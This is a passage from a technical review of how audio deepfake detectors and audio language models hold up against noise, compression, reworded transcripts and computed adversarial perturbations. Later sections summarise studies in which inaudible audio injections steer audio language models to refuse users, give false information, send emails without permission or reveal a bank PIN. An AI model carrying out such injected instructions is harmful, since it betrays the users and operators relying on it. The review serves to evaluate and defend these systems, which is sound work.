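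Three other combinations of model and voice in direct mode also have a success rate of 100%, but their clean accuracies are 0.5%, 3.1% and 4.0%, so the denominators are very small, though not zero. The published direct-mode average of 71.75% includes all four figures and gives each combination equal weight. The reasoning-mode average is 61.73%, so reasoning seems to offer some protection, although Nguyen and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

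Counting flipped verdicts gives a different result. If every combination had the same number of recordings, the published figures imply the following totals:

| | Direct mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 61.6% | 86.3% |
| Accuracy under attack | 27.0% | 36.9% |
| Average of the 20 success rates | 71.75% | 61.73% |
| Flipped verdicts as a share of all initially correct ones | 56.2% | 57.3% |

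By the last measure, the two modes are almost equally easy to attack. Reasoning mode still gives more correct verdicts after the attack, but mainly because it gave more before the attack.

### A detector that labels most speech fake

TAPAS also attacked two commercial detectors, labelled API-A and API-B in the paper, with 100 fakes from each of four synthesisers. With OpenAI's synthesiser, the attack succeeded 66.3% of the time against API-A and 4% against API-B. With the other three, it never succeeded against API-B.

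API-B recognised only 28.1% of the real speech in a separate set of unaltered recordings and labelled the rest fake. A detector biased towards calling speech fake also resists attempts to pass fakes as real, so API-B looks almost immune to them.

API-A recognised 63.0% of the real speech, so it had more opportunity to make the error that the attacker wanted. The bias may not be the whole explanation, though, since API-B could also be less sensitive to wording. To check, the evaluator could adjust both detectors' thresholds until they accept the same share of real speech, and then repeat the attack. The evaluator would also need to attack real recordings. Without those results, a buyer cannot conclude that API-B is more robust.

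### What 100 trials can show

API-B's 4% comes from four successes in 100 trials, all on fakes that it had initially caught. A confidence interval shows which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with such a result. For small percentages, the Wilson interval works better than the familiar "plus or minus" formula. With an observed rate p, n trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

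(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.04 and n = 100, the interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, so the true rate could be more than twice the reported one. Even with zero successes in 100 trials, the true rate could be as high as 3.7%. For API-A, 63 successes out of 95 initially correct verdicts give an interval of 56% to 75%. The test was large enough to show that the two detectors responded differently, but too small to measure API-B's rate precisely. Estimating a 4% rate to within about one percentage point would take nearly 1,500 trials.

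Measuring small differences between groups takes even more recordings. In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) used 10,240 clips to test whether their company's detector was equally accurate on harmless and fraudulent sentences. They required the whole 99% interval for the difference to lie within two points of zero. With 2,560 real recordings of each kind, the interval ran from −1.5 to +1.0 points, which met the requirement. As a control, they split the harmless real recordings at random into two halves of 1,280. The interval then ran from −2.7 to +0.8 points and failed, although the halves differed only by chance. They measured average accuracy on ordinary sentences and did not search for wording that would fool the detector, so their findings do not contradict the TAPAS results.

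All these intervals assume independent trials. Attacks on recordings that share a speaker or a sentence tend to succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is larger. *Proteus* kept 4,847 altered versions for testing, but they came from only eight recordings. More versions of the same eight would add little information about other speakers.

### Real to fake and fake to real

Overall accuracy can hide which error an attack causes. In *DeePen*, Müller and colleagues added random noise to recordings from ASVspoof 2019 and tested several conventional detectors. Two of them produced mirror-image results:

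| Detector | Real speech, clean | Real speech, noisy | Fakes, clean | Fakes, noisy | Average, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw PC-DARTS | 99% | 18% | 93% | 100% | 59% |
| RawNet2 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 18% | 59% |

Both detectors average 59% on the noisy recordings. A fraudster could use noise to get cloned voices past RawNet2 but not Raw PC-DARTS, while someone trying to discredit a genuine recording could use it against Raw PC-DARTS but not RawNet2. Separate attack success rates for real and fake speech would show this difference.

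An overall attack success rate near 50% is particularly suspect because the attack may have affected only one class. In *SARA*, granite-speech in direct mode had a clean accuracy of 99.9%, and a group of alterations that included volume changes and echo flipped 50.0% of its correct verdicts. If half the test recordings were real, the attack could have flipped the verdicts on half of each class, or on every real recording and no fakes. Nguyen and colleagues do not split the figure by class, so a reader cannot tell which happened.

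### Averages over attacks and voices

The 58% success rate for AASIST-2 and the British male voice is an average over four ways of choosing replacement words, whose individual rates ranged from 34.8% to 77.0%. An attacker who could try all four on each recording would succeed at least 77.0% of the time, and probably more, because different methods may change the detector's decision on different recordings.

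An average can also hide a faulty run. Nguyen and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 56.6% for CLAD and an American male voice. In three of the four runs, clean accuracy was 99.8% and the attack succeeded between 35.4% and 50.1% of the time. In the fourth, clean accuracy was 34.0% and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. The unaltered recordings should have been the same in every run, so something other than the attack probably changed. Without the fourth run, the average falls to 42.2%.

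Attack success can vary just as much between voices. With the same synthesiser and the same four methods, the attack on RawNet-2 succeeded 75.6% of the time for the American female voice and never for the American male one. Reporting only the average across the synthesiser's four voices, 29%, would hide this difference. An attacker who can choose the voice will choose the one that works best, so the highest rate matters more than the average. When the attacker must imitate a particular person, the evaluator should test a clone of that person's voice.

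## Testing with noise, timing changes, echo and compression

Ordinary recordings pick up noise, echo and changes in volume, and a forger can add the same effects with free editing software. *CLAD* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested conventional detectors with seven alterations of this kind. *Analyzing Reasoning Shifts in Audio Deepfake Detection under Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen and Le, 2026), an earlier version of the *SARA* study, sorted six of the seven into three recipes and used them to test four audio language models. None of the recipes includes compression, so the evidence on MP3, phone codecs and newer forms of compression comes from tests of conventional detectors.

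### The three recipes

| Recipe | Alteration | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | White noise | Signal-to-noise ratio of 15 to 25 decibels |
| Noise | Everyday sounds, such as wind, rain or coughing | Signal-to-noise ratio of 5 to 20 decibels |
| Timing | Time-stretching | 0.90, 0.95, 1.05 or 1.10 times |
| Timing | Time shift | 0.1, 1 or 2 seconds |
| Volume, fades and echo | Volume change | 0.5 to 2 times the original amplitude |
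| Volume, fades and echo | Fade-in or fade-out | Up to half the recording |
| Volume, fades and echo | Echo | Delay of 0.06 to 0.125 seconds, at 20% to 50% of the original amplitude |

Nguyen and Le call the second recipe "Time & Pitch", but it includes no pitch shift. Wu and colleagues had left pitch shifts out because shifting the pitch can make speech sound unnatural and the speaker harder to recognise.

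The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise:

ratio in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power).

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels, the speech has about 316 times the power of the noise, and at 5 decibels it has about three times. White noise has equal power at all frequencies, so it covers the faintest parts of a recording first, such as breaths and weak high frequencies. A detector that relies on traces of synthesis in those parts may no longer find them. It may also mistake the noise for a sign of synthesis.

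Time-stretching changes the speed of speech but keeps its pitch. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping pieces, converts each into its component frequencies, changes the spacing between the pieces and converts them back into a waveform. This changes the rhythm and pauses, and the conversion can add artefacts. A time shift moves a section from the end of the recording to the beginning. Nearly all the sound stays the same, but the recording may now start in the middle of a word. Detectors that read only a fixed length, such as the four seconds used by Wu and colleagues, may also receive a different part of a long recording.

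A volume change multiplies every number in the waveform by the same factor. Listeners barely notice a modest change, but a detector that works on the raw waveform receives different numbers throughout. A fade multiplies the waveform by a curve that rises from zero or falls to it, which removes most of the evidence at one end. An echo adds a weaker, delayed copy of the sound,

y(t) = x(t) + αx(t − δ),

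where α is the strength of the echo and δ its delay. The copy reinforces some frequencies and partly cancels others. With α = 0.5, the amplitude of a steady tone can rise to 1.5 times its original value or fall to half, depending on its frequency. The echo also fills short pauses that might otherwise have been suspiciously silent.

### Results for four audio language models

Each cell gives the figure for direct mode, then for reasoning mode. The last three columns are attack success rates.

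| Model | Clean accuracy | Noise | Timing | Volume, fades and echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 99.1% / 97.1% | 50.3% / 54.2% | 16.0% / 33.7% | 43.5% / 49.3% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 94.4% / 88.8% | 34.5% / 44.8% | 47.8% / 46.8% | 39.9% / 46.8% |
| gemma-3n | 99.8% / 77.3% | 41.7% / 51.1% | 34.1% / 48.1% | 16.0% / 48.1% |
| granite-speech | 99.9% / 82.1% | 12.1% / 48.6% | 41.2% / 50.5% | 50.0% / 50.0% |

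In direct mode, the ranking of the models depends on the recipe. Granite-speech had the lowest attack success rate under noise and the highest under volume changes, fades and echo. Qwen2-Audio lost half of its correct verdicts to noise but only 16.0% to timing changes. Buyers who expect noisy phone calls could therefore choose a different model from buyers who expect edited clips.

Reasoning mode had the higher attack success rate in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the average rose from 35.6% to 47.7%. The largest increase was for granite-speech under noise, from 12.1% to 48.6%. Its accuracy under attack fell from about 88% to 42%, partly because its clean accuracy was also lower in reasoning mode. For Qwen2-Audio under timing changes, the attack success rate rose from 16.0% to 33.7%. Reasoning mode had the lower rate only for Phi-4-multimodal under timing changes, by one percentage point.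 The models' written analyses may help explain why reasoning makes them more vulnerable to these attacks.

Because Nguyen and Le drew the settings at random, the results measure tolerance of common corruption, not the worst an attacker could do. The ranges also leave out some harsher conditions. Wu and colleagues, for example, cut the volume to a tenth, which harmed conventional detectors far more than halving it did.

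### Rates close to 50%

Eleven of the twelve reasoning-mode rates are between 44% and 55%. If about half the test recordings are real, these rates, like granite-speech's 50.0% in direct mode, could arise because a model gives nearly every altered recording the same label.

Nguyen and Le do not state how many of the recordings in this test were real, but the clean accuracies give some indication. A model's accuracy and F1 scores on the full ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set, where about one recording in ten is real, can be used to calculate the shares of real and fake recordings it judges correctly. The average of those two shares, called the balanced accuracy, is the accuracy to expect on an evenly split test set.

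| Model and mode | Accuracy on the full set | Expected with an even split | Clean accuracy in the attack test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, direct | 98.0% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio, reasoning | 98.2% | 97.4% | 97.1% |
| Phi-4-multimodal, direct | 97.8% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-multimodal, reasoning | 96.4% | 91.9% | 88.8% |
| granite-speech, reasoning | 96.1% | 83.8% | 82.1% |

In all five cases the attack test's figure is closer to the one expected with an even split, so about half the recordings were probably real. On such a test set, a switch to "fake" for every recording would produce an attack success rate of

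r / (r + f),

where r is the share of real speech that the model initially judges correctly and f is the same share for fakes. For Phi-4-multimodal in reasoning mode this comes to about 47%, close to its actual rates of 44.8% to 46.8%. For granite-speech in direct mode it comes to 50%, exactly its rate under volume changes, fades and echo.

The same explanation does not fit granite-speech in reasoning mode, where the results look more like guessing. The model recognises only about 68% of real speech to begin with, so switching every verdict to "fake" would flip about 41% of its correct verdicts, and switching every verdict to "real" would flip about 59%. The actual rates were between 48.6% and 50.5%, close to the 50% that random verdicts would produce whatever the mix of real and fake recordings.

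There is also some evidence that the alterations did not push Qwen2-Audio towards a single label. For a separate test of how accurately models describe sound, Nguyen and Le selected altered recordings that Qwen2-Audio had misjudged, 25 of them real and 25 fake. The alterations therefore caused errors in both directions, although one recipe might still have pushed verdicts towards "fake" and another towards "real".

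A rate near 50% could also arise if one alteration in a recipe caused all the errors and half the recordings received it. The paper does not specify whether each recording received one alteration or several. Without separate results for real speech, for fakes and for each alteration, we cannot tell which explanation is right.

### Conventional detectors under similar alterations

Wu and colleagues altered only the fake recordings in ASVspoof 2019. They kept each detector's threshold at the value that gave equal error rates on unaltered recordings, then measured what share of the altered fakes passed as real. The table gives the highest rate across the settings tried for each alteration, except for noise, where it gives the rate at 15 decibels.

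| Detector | Unaltered | White noise | Volume cut | Fade | Echo | Time-stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 4.60% | 18.00% | 36.62% | 30.42% | 3.55% | 0.44% |
| AASIST | 0.83% | 0.07% | 9.12% | 31.22% | 0.23% | 0.16% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 1.63% | 51.28% | 10.11% | 11.55% | 2.18% | 0.20% |
| SAMO | 1.09% | 0.22% | 7.67% | 28.24% | 0.15% | 0.01% |

Fading was the most effective alteration against AASIST and SAMO, while Res-TSSDNet was much more vulnerable to noise. The CLAD detector, which Wu and colleagues trained on the same kinds of alteration, accepted at most 1.63% of the fakes in any of these single-alteration tests.

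The low rates are harder to interpret. AASIST accepted fewer noisy fakes than clean ones, apparently because it treats noise as a sign of synthesis. Time-stretching made fakes easier to catch for all four detectors, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it leaves artefacts similar to those of synthetic speech. If so, stretched real speech might also look fake, but they did not test it, which also makes their results hard to compare with those for the audio language models.

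Combining two alterations can make a detector accept far more fakes than either one alone. RawNet2 accepted about 37% of fakes after the volume cut and 18% after white noise, but 86% after both. The order also matters. AASIST accepted 15.5% of fakes when the fade came after the noise but only 1.0% when it came before, probably because a later fade quiets the noise along with the speech, whereas later noise fills the part the fade has made quiet.

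### Ten detectors and eighteen corruptions

Li, Chen and Wei (2025) tested a wider range of alterations in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*. They trained ten conventional detectors, five of them built on large pretrained encoders such as Whisper, on WaveFake, a dataset whose fakes all derive from recordings of one English reader. The ten detectors' accuracy on unaltered recordings ranged from 94.2% to 99.96%. They then applied 18 corruptions and concentrated on versions that scored at least 3 out of 5 on ViSQOL, an automatic estimate of how good a recording sounds to people.

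Most of the detectors remained accurate when noise was added, especially those with large pretrained encoders. Pitch shifts of up to two semitones and changes in speed reduced accuracy more, even when the recordings still sounded good. Pitch shifting moves the fine frequency patterns that a detector may have learned, while stretching a recording changes its patterns over time. The effect of echo varied widely between detectors. A delay of 0.1 seconds reduced accuracy from above 98% to 55.8% for the detector built on Wav2Vec2, 82.3% for the one built on HuBERT (another speech encoder) and about 90% for the one built on Whisper.

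These results seem to contradict Wu and colleagues, who found that stretching made fakes easier to catch, but the measurements differ. Nearly all the accuracies that Li and colleagues report for unaltered recordings equal 100% minus the equal error rate, because they used the threshold that gives that rate. If they chose a new threshold for each corruption, their figures measure how well the scores still separate real speech from fake. Stretching could reduce that separation by making every recording look more synthetic, while a detector with a fixed threshold would still catch fakes but reject more real speech. Resetting the threshold could also hide errors that noise would cause in a deployed detector, so the finding that most models tolerate noise needs some caution.

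In tests by Li and colleagues, high-pass filtering, which removes low frequencies, did more harm overall than low-pass filtering, which removes high ones. This suggests that low frequencies matter more, so their inference that many detectors depend on high frequencies appears to be backwards. Their result for Whisper also differs from the experiments by Ge and colleagues, where removing the highest band did the most damage. The two studies used different recordings and filters, so a buyer can't assume that every detector built on Whisper relies on the same band.

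Li and colleagues also compared five sizes of Whisper. Larger versions were more robust on average to noise, edits and compression, but the gains shrank as the models grew. This may be relevant to audio language models that use Whisper as their encoder, but the study did not connect Whisper to a language model. Qwen2-Audio, which uses a large Whisper encoder, had its highest attack success rates under noise, so a large encoder is evidently not enough to make a model robust to noise.

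In a smaller test, the team altered speech generated by ElevenLabs and submitted it to the company's own detector, which estimates whether ElevenLabs generated a recording. Most alterations failed to fool the detector or did so only when they noticeably degraded the sound, but time-stretching succeeded at every level of severity. The test used only ten samples for each alteration and level, and it counted the answer "uncertain" as a failure of the detector.

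### Compression

MP3, Opus and similar codecs shrink a recording by discarding details that listeners are unlikely to miss, including some that detectors use. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the sound of MP3 at eight kilobits per second was still rated acceptable by the automatic quality measure, but most detectors lost substantial accuracy.

Neural codecs can be more disruptive because they can give genuine speech some of the same artefacts as synthetic speech. An encoder network turns each short stretch of sound into a few entries from a learned list, and a decoder network generates a new waveform from those entries, keeping the words and the voice. Many recent speech synthesisers use the same kind of decoder as their last step.

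Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested seven conventional detectors with seven neural codecs. They compressed both real and fake speech and kept the original labels. Three of the detectors were trained on data that included real speech passed through neural codecs and labelled fake, a common substitute for speech from synthesisers that are not publicly available. The table gives equal error rates on ASVspoof 2019. The columns for ordinary codecs combine MP3, AAC and Opus, at 12 and 96 kilobits per second.

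| Detector | Codec speech labelled fake in training | Unaltered | Ordinary codecs, 12 kbit/s | Ordinary codecs, 96 kbit/s | Neural codecs, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R-SLS | No | 0.24% | 7.33% | 0.24% | 6.21% |
| CLAD | No | 1.11% | 4.09% | 1.20% | 6.94% |
| AASIST | No | 0.83% | 13.13% | 0.91% | 7.54% |
| RawNet2 with RawBoost | No | 3.81% | 4.42% | 3.77% | 9.28% |
| Wav2Vec2 with AASIST | Yes | 3.81% | 14.87% | 3.90% | 17.59% |
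| MMS-300M | Yes | 0.69% | 18.34% | 0.87% | 29.47% |
| XLS-R-2B | Yes | 0.15% | 15.72% | 0.22% | 30.23% |

XLS-R-2B was the best detector on unaltered recordings and the worst under neural compression. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the last three detectors learned to associate codec artefacts with fake speech because they were trained on codec speech. The results on this dataset support that conclusion, but the detectors also differ in size, encoder and other training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on codec speech.

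The pattern is less clear on the other two datasets. On In-the-Wild, for example, neural compression raised the equal error rate of XLS-R-SLS from 7.46% to 25.43%, and that of XLS-R-2B from 1.32% to 27.77%. AASIST and CLAD were already so inaccurate there that compression could not make them much worse.

Abdullah and colleagues also describe neural codecs as far more harmful than ordinary ones for every system, but their results contain exceptions. For AASIST and XLS-R-SLS on ASVspoof 2019, ordinary compression at 12 kilobits per second did more damage than the average neural codec. AASIST's equal error rate with neural codecs ranged from 1.62% for DAC to 18.15% for WavTokenizer, so a detector's result with one neural codec is weak evidence of how it will handle another.

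Abdullah and colleagues infer that detectors often label compressed real speech "fake", but they report only equal error rates, which do not separate real speech labelled fake from fake speech labelled real. One result makes the inference more plausible. On the Fake or Real dataset, XLS-R-2B had an equal error rate of 64.83% on speech compressed with WavTokenizer, which is worse than guessing. The model must have tended to score compressed real speech as more synthetic than compressed fake speech.

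### Searching for harmful combinations

The tests so far apply settings that researchers chose beforehand or drew at random. In *Proteus*, Müller and colleagues instead use the detector's scores to choose settings. Their library has 35 types of everyday alteration, including phone codecs, room echo, background music and lost data packets, with about 110 settings in total. Applying three alterations in a row would allow about 1.3 million combinations (110³) for each recording, too many to test.

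The search therefore proceeds in stages, first applying each setting on its own and ranking the results by how far they move the detector's score. It then keeps the most effective settings, adds every suitable second alteration to each, and repeats the process. Müller and colleagues also designed a version that learns which alteration to try next, but they had not finished evaluating it.

The detector scores speech on a scale from 0 (real) to 1 (fake). In one test, a real recording's score rose by 0.39 after simulated room echo, another 0.33 after MP3 compression and another 0.24 after a noise-removal filter, for a total of 0.96. Echo followed by Opus compression raised another score by 0.99.

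Some steps seem to matter mainly because they increase the effect of later steps. In another combination, automatic volume adjustment added only 0.13, but the MP3 compression after it added 0.51. Müller and colleagues suggest that the volume adjustment prepared the signal for the larger change. That is possible, but they withhold the exact settings and their published examples do not include the same combination without the volume adjustment, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.51 it caused.

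Müller and colleagues suspect that real speech was the easier target because echo and compression produce glitches like those of older synthesisers, which the detector had learned to recognise. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for time-stretching, but neither team tested its explanation directly.

Resemble AI makes the detector and uses the failures to retrain it, so it has an interest in presenting this process as effective. Its examples are still credible evidence that the detector had serious weaknesses. The paper does not report how often the search changed the detector's verdict. Because the search is guided by this detector's scores, it may miss the combinations that another detector would handle worst.

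## Testing with perturbations computed against the model

The *Proteus* search chooses from ready-made alterations, such as echo and MP3 compression. An attacker who has the detector's parameters can instead calculate a separate change for every sample in the waveform. Such changes, some too faint to hear, have defeated conventional detectors and made audio language models write sentences the attacker chose. Nobody appears to have published a test of such changes on an audio language model that judges whether speech is real or fake, so the evidence about these detectors is indirect.

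### How an attacker computes the change

Let x be a fake recording and δ the change, a list of small numbers that the attacker adds to the waveform. As before, f and r are the model's scores for "Fake" and "Real". The attacker looks for the δ that

maximises r(x + δ) − f(x + δ), with |δₜ| ≤ ε for every t.

The verdict becomes "real" once the difference rises above zero. The limit ε caps how much each sample value in the waveform can change, which keeps the perturbation quiet. To make real speech look fake, the attacker swaps r and f.

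In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's parameters to calculate how slightly increasing each number in the waveform would change the difference. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the parameters, but the attack keeps them fixed and adjusts the recording. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every number by ε in whichever direction helps the attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates after each one. Other methods, such as C&W (named after Carlini and Wagner) and DeepFool, look for the smallest change to the recording that changes the verdict.

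A simplified example shows why a faint change can have a large effect. Suppose a small change to each of the 64,000 numbers in a four-second recording can shift the score difference up or down by one unit. A computed change makes all the shifts go the same way, for a total of 64,000 units. With random noise of the same size, most of the shifts cancel out and the total is typically about 250 units (the square root of 64,000). A detector's tolerance of random noise is therefore weak evidence that it can withstand a computed change.

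Attackers without the parameters have two options. In a transferred attack, they compute the change on a different model and hope it also works on the target. In a query-based attack, they submit slightly different versions of the recording and use the returned scores to estimate which changes help. Estimating the effect of 64,000 numbers can take a great many queries.

The limit ε only roughly controls how audible a perturbation is. Loud speech may hide a change that would be obvious in a pause, so a careful test also needs people to listen to the perturbed audio.

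### White-box attacks on conventional detectors

An early study, *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (Kawa, Plata and Syga, 2022), did ask ten volunteers to rate altered recordings, and it set its weakest attack level so that the volunteers could not hear the distortion. The team trained three detectors on a mixture of three datasets, with fakes from over 100 generation methods, and then attacked them. The table gives equal error rates at the weakest level. FAB, like DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that flips the detector's decision.

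| Detector | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 2.3% | 81.3% | 95.0% | 63.1% |
| SpecRNet | 2.6% | 96.8% | 98.0% | 68.3% |
| RawNet3 | 1.8% | 21.2% | 31.0% | 74.3% |

Rates above 50%, which are worse than guessing, are possible because the attack altered both classes, pushing each towards the wrong label.

RawNet3 would have looked fairly robust to anyone who tried only FGSM. The larger comparison by Uddin and colleagues contains a similar case. They trained twelve conventional detectors on three datasets and tested them on five. Six of the detectors read the raw waveform and six read spectrograms. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "synthetic" score than a randomly chosen real recording, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. These are the averages for the six raw-waveform detectors:

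| Attack | AUC on ASVspoof 2019 | AUC over all five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| FGSM | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| PGD | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| C&W | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The ASVspoof 2019 column is more informative about the attacks, because the five-dataset average was already low on unaltered recordings. One of the six detectors had an AUC of 0.88 on ASVspoof 2019 after FGSM, a one-step attack, and 0.07 after PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have missed nearly all of that detector's weakness.

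AUC may understate the damage done by C&W and DeepFool, which look mild here. If an attack stops as soon as it moves a fake's score past the threshold, the detector misclassifies the fake even though it still ranks above most real speech. Attack success rates would show whether this happened, but the study's tables do not include them. The attacks also differed in how much they could change the recording, so the table does not rank them fairly.

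The results for the six spectrogram detectors are less reliable. Their average AUC fell from 0.86 to between 0.35 and 0.37 under all four attacks, but on one dataset each detector's published scores are identical for every attack. Four different methods are unlikely to produce identical results, so the table probably contains an error.

### Attacking a detector through a substitute

In tests by Kawa and colleagues, attacks did less damage when they were computed on a different detector from the one attacked. Changes computed on SpecRNet raised LCNN's equal error rate to 20.0% on average, and changes computed on LCNN raised SpecRNet's to 32.4%. RawNet3's rate never rose above 12.7% under attacks computed on either of the other two. The team suggests that attacks transfer best between networks of similar size, since RawNet3 has over 30 times as many parameters as either of the others. But RawNet3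 also has a different design and reads the raw waveform, and three detectors are too few to separate these explanations.

An attacker who makes the fakes can also train the synthesiser itself to evade detection. In *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026) retrained a waveform generator so that the detector RawNet2 would score its speech as real, while the generator's ordinary training objective preserved the sound quality. RawNet2's equal error rate rose from 5.8% to 39.1%. The equal error rate of AASIST, a detector not used in the retraining, rose from 0.85% to 21.1%.

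That is substantial transfer, but the detectors may have been unusually fragile. All their synthetic training examples came from the original version of the same generator, and some detectors fail after a change as small as a new random seed in the synthesiser. Retraining the generator for equally long without RawNet2's feedback would be a useful control. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of AASIST's decline came from the attack and how much from unfamiliar fakes.

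### Forcing an audio language model's answer

Attacks on audio language models usually try to make the model write a particular sentence. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, did this to Qwen2-Audio without using the parameters of its language model. They ran a synthetic recording of a target phrase through the encoder and saved the output. They then computed a single noise pattern that moves the encoder's output towards the saved one when added to other people's speech. The language model therefore receives roughly the same input as if someone had spoken the phrase.

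The same pattern works on recordings and speakers that played no part in computing it. Ziv and colleagues tested each pattern on 1,000 recordings from each of three new datasets. They counted a success only when the model's transcription matched the target phrase, though they also accepted close spellings of the wake phrase. Average success was 92.6% for "unlock the door", 91.5% for a threat to delete the user's data, and 72.8% for the wake phrase. Random noise with the same amplitude limit never succeeded. The researchers describe the computed noise as subtle because its amplitude is low and it leaves only a faint trace in a spectrogram. But they also cite research showing that simple distortion measures match human judgments poorly, so the claim needs a listening test.

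*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* covers more models and more ambitious goals, but assumes full access to the model's parameters. The attacker alters a recording that someone else will give to the model, without knowing what that person will ask. The altered recording contains no audible command, but it makes the model begin its answer with a sentence the attacker chose, which the model may then treat as an instruction. The attacks aimed to make the model refuse the user's request, give false information, send emails without permission or claim it could not hear the audio.

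Across 13 models, the attack's average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of goal, when tested on user requests that were not used to compute it. SpeechGPT was the main exception, at 15% to 42%. It represents sound with only 1,000 audio tokens, which the paper suggests gives the attacker fewer ways to change the input. The attack disguises its changes as room echo. The low distortion figures exclude this echo because they compare the altered clip with an echoing copy of the original.

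The team also tested commercial services with altered recordings that had already succeeded on a local model. Recordings made with open versions of Phi-4-multimodal and Voxtral-Mini succeeded 52% to 98% of the time on the hosted versions, depending on the attacker's goal. The Voxtral-Mini recordings succeeded 14% to 65% of the time on Voxtral-Small, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. A shared encoder therefore helped the attacker, but much less than a close copy of the whole model did.

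### Perturbations that survive compression

Most recordings pass through a codec before they reach a detector, and compression can erase small computed perturbations. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that computed noise could steer an audio language model even when played through a loudspeaker across a room. It also reports that passing the sound through a neural codec was a highly effective defence, but that attackers could probably adapt to it.

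*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) presents CodecAttack, a method designed to survive compression. It changes a neural codec's numerical representation of the recording, then converts the result back into sound. The change therefore consists of sounds that the codec can reproduce, mostly at the low frequencies that other codecs also preserve. While computing the change, the attacker repeatedly compresses the recording and checks the model's response.

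CodecAttack needs white-box access to the target model, and the team tested it on Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. In one scenario, Qwen2-Audio acted as a bank's voice agent, and the attacker tried to make it reveal a PIN or confirm a transfer. CodecAttack succeeded on 88% of 50 recordings after Opus compression at 128 kilobits per second. An attack on the waveform that also accounted for this compression, at a similar signal-to-noise ratio, succeeded on 26%. With AAC compression, CodecAttack's success rate on the same task was 2%.

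In another scenario, the closest published case to an authenticity verdict, the models checked 40 music clips for AI-generated content, and the attacker wanted them to answer "human-produced". The table shows how often the answers contained the target wording.

| Model | No compression | MP3, 128 kbit/s | Opus, 64 kbit/s | Opus, 16 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 97.5% | 95.0% | 87.5% | 17.5% |
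| Qwen2.5-Omni | 95.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 22.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 97.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 2.5% |

Roh and colleagues do not report how the models classified the unaltered clips, so these rates are not attack success rates in the sense used for detectors. If a model already labeled most of the clips human-produced, its rate would be high even if the attack changed few answers. The models also had no special training for detection, and the clips were music.

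The changes were also large. The average signal-to-noise ratio for these clips was about 4 decibels, so the music had only about two and a half times the power of the change. For the altered speech in the bank scenario, an automatic measure predicted good intelligibility but poor sound quality. A fraudster could perhaps blame the poor quality on a bad connection, but a listener might become suspicious.

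### Would this work on a real-or-fake verdict?

Nguyen and colleagues tested their five models with preset alterations and reworded transcripts, but did not compute changes to the waveform. Attacks on other tasks have succeeded against four of the same model families: Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-multimodal, gemma-3n and Audio Flamingo 3. Fine-tuning a model as a detector changes it, but an attacker who has the fine-tuned parameters can compute the attack on the fine-tuned model.

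In some ways, a detector is an easier target than a voice assistant. In direct mode the attacker needs to change only one word of the output, whereas the attacks above had to produce whole phrases or sentences. In a small test on three music clips, Roh and colleagues could reliably force up to eight words, but the attack collapsed at 32. An operator who always asks the same question also makes the attack easier, because the perturbation doesn't have to work for unknown requests. Together with the results on conventional detectors, this makes it likely that a white-box attack would flip many direct-mode verdicts, though it is unknown how faint the perturbation could be.

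An attack is much less certain to succeed without the fine-tuned parameters. Many audio language models use a publicly available encoder, and if the developer leaves it frozen during fine-tuning, attackers have an exact copy. But the encoder-only attack changes which words the model recognizes, which would not necessarily change whether it classifies the voice as real. The attacker would have to imitate the features the detector associates with bona fide speech, and fine-tuning may change which features those are.

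Experiments by Ge and colleagues suggest that detectors with related encoders can rely on different parts of the sound. When they removed the frequencies between 800 and 2,400 hertz, the equal error rate of a detector built on Whisper rose from 8.29% to 25.34% for fake background sounds. Qwen2-Audio also has a Whisper encoder, but the error rate of a version fine-tuned to answer "real" or "fake" fell slightly, from 12.91% to 11.11%. Removing a frequency band is a much cruder test than a computed attack, so this only hints that weaknesses may not transfer between such detectors. CodecAttack's changes did not transfer between its three target models at all.

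Reasoning mode adds another difficulty because the altered sound may change the written analysis, and with it the verdict, in ways the attacker did not plan. Forcing the whole analysis word for word looks unrealistic given the collapse at 32 words, but forcing a few misleading observations might be enough.

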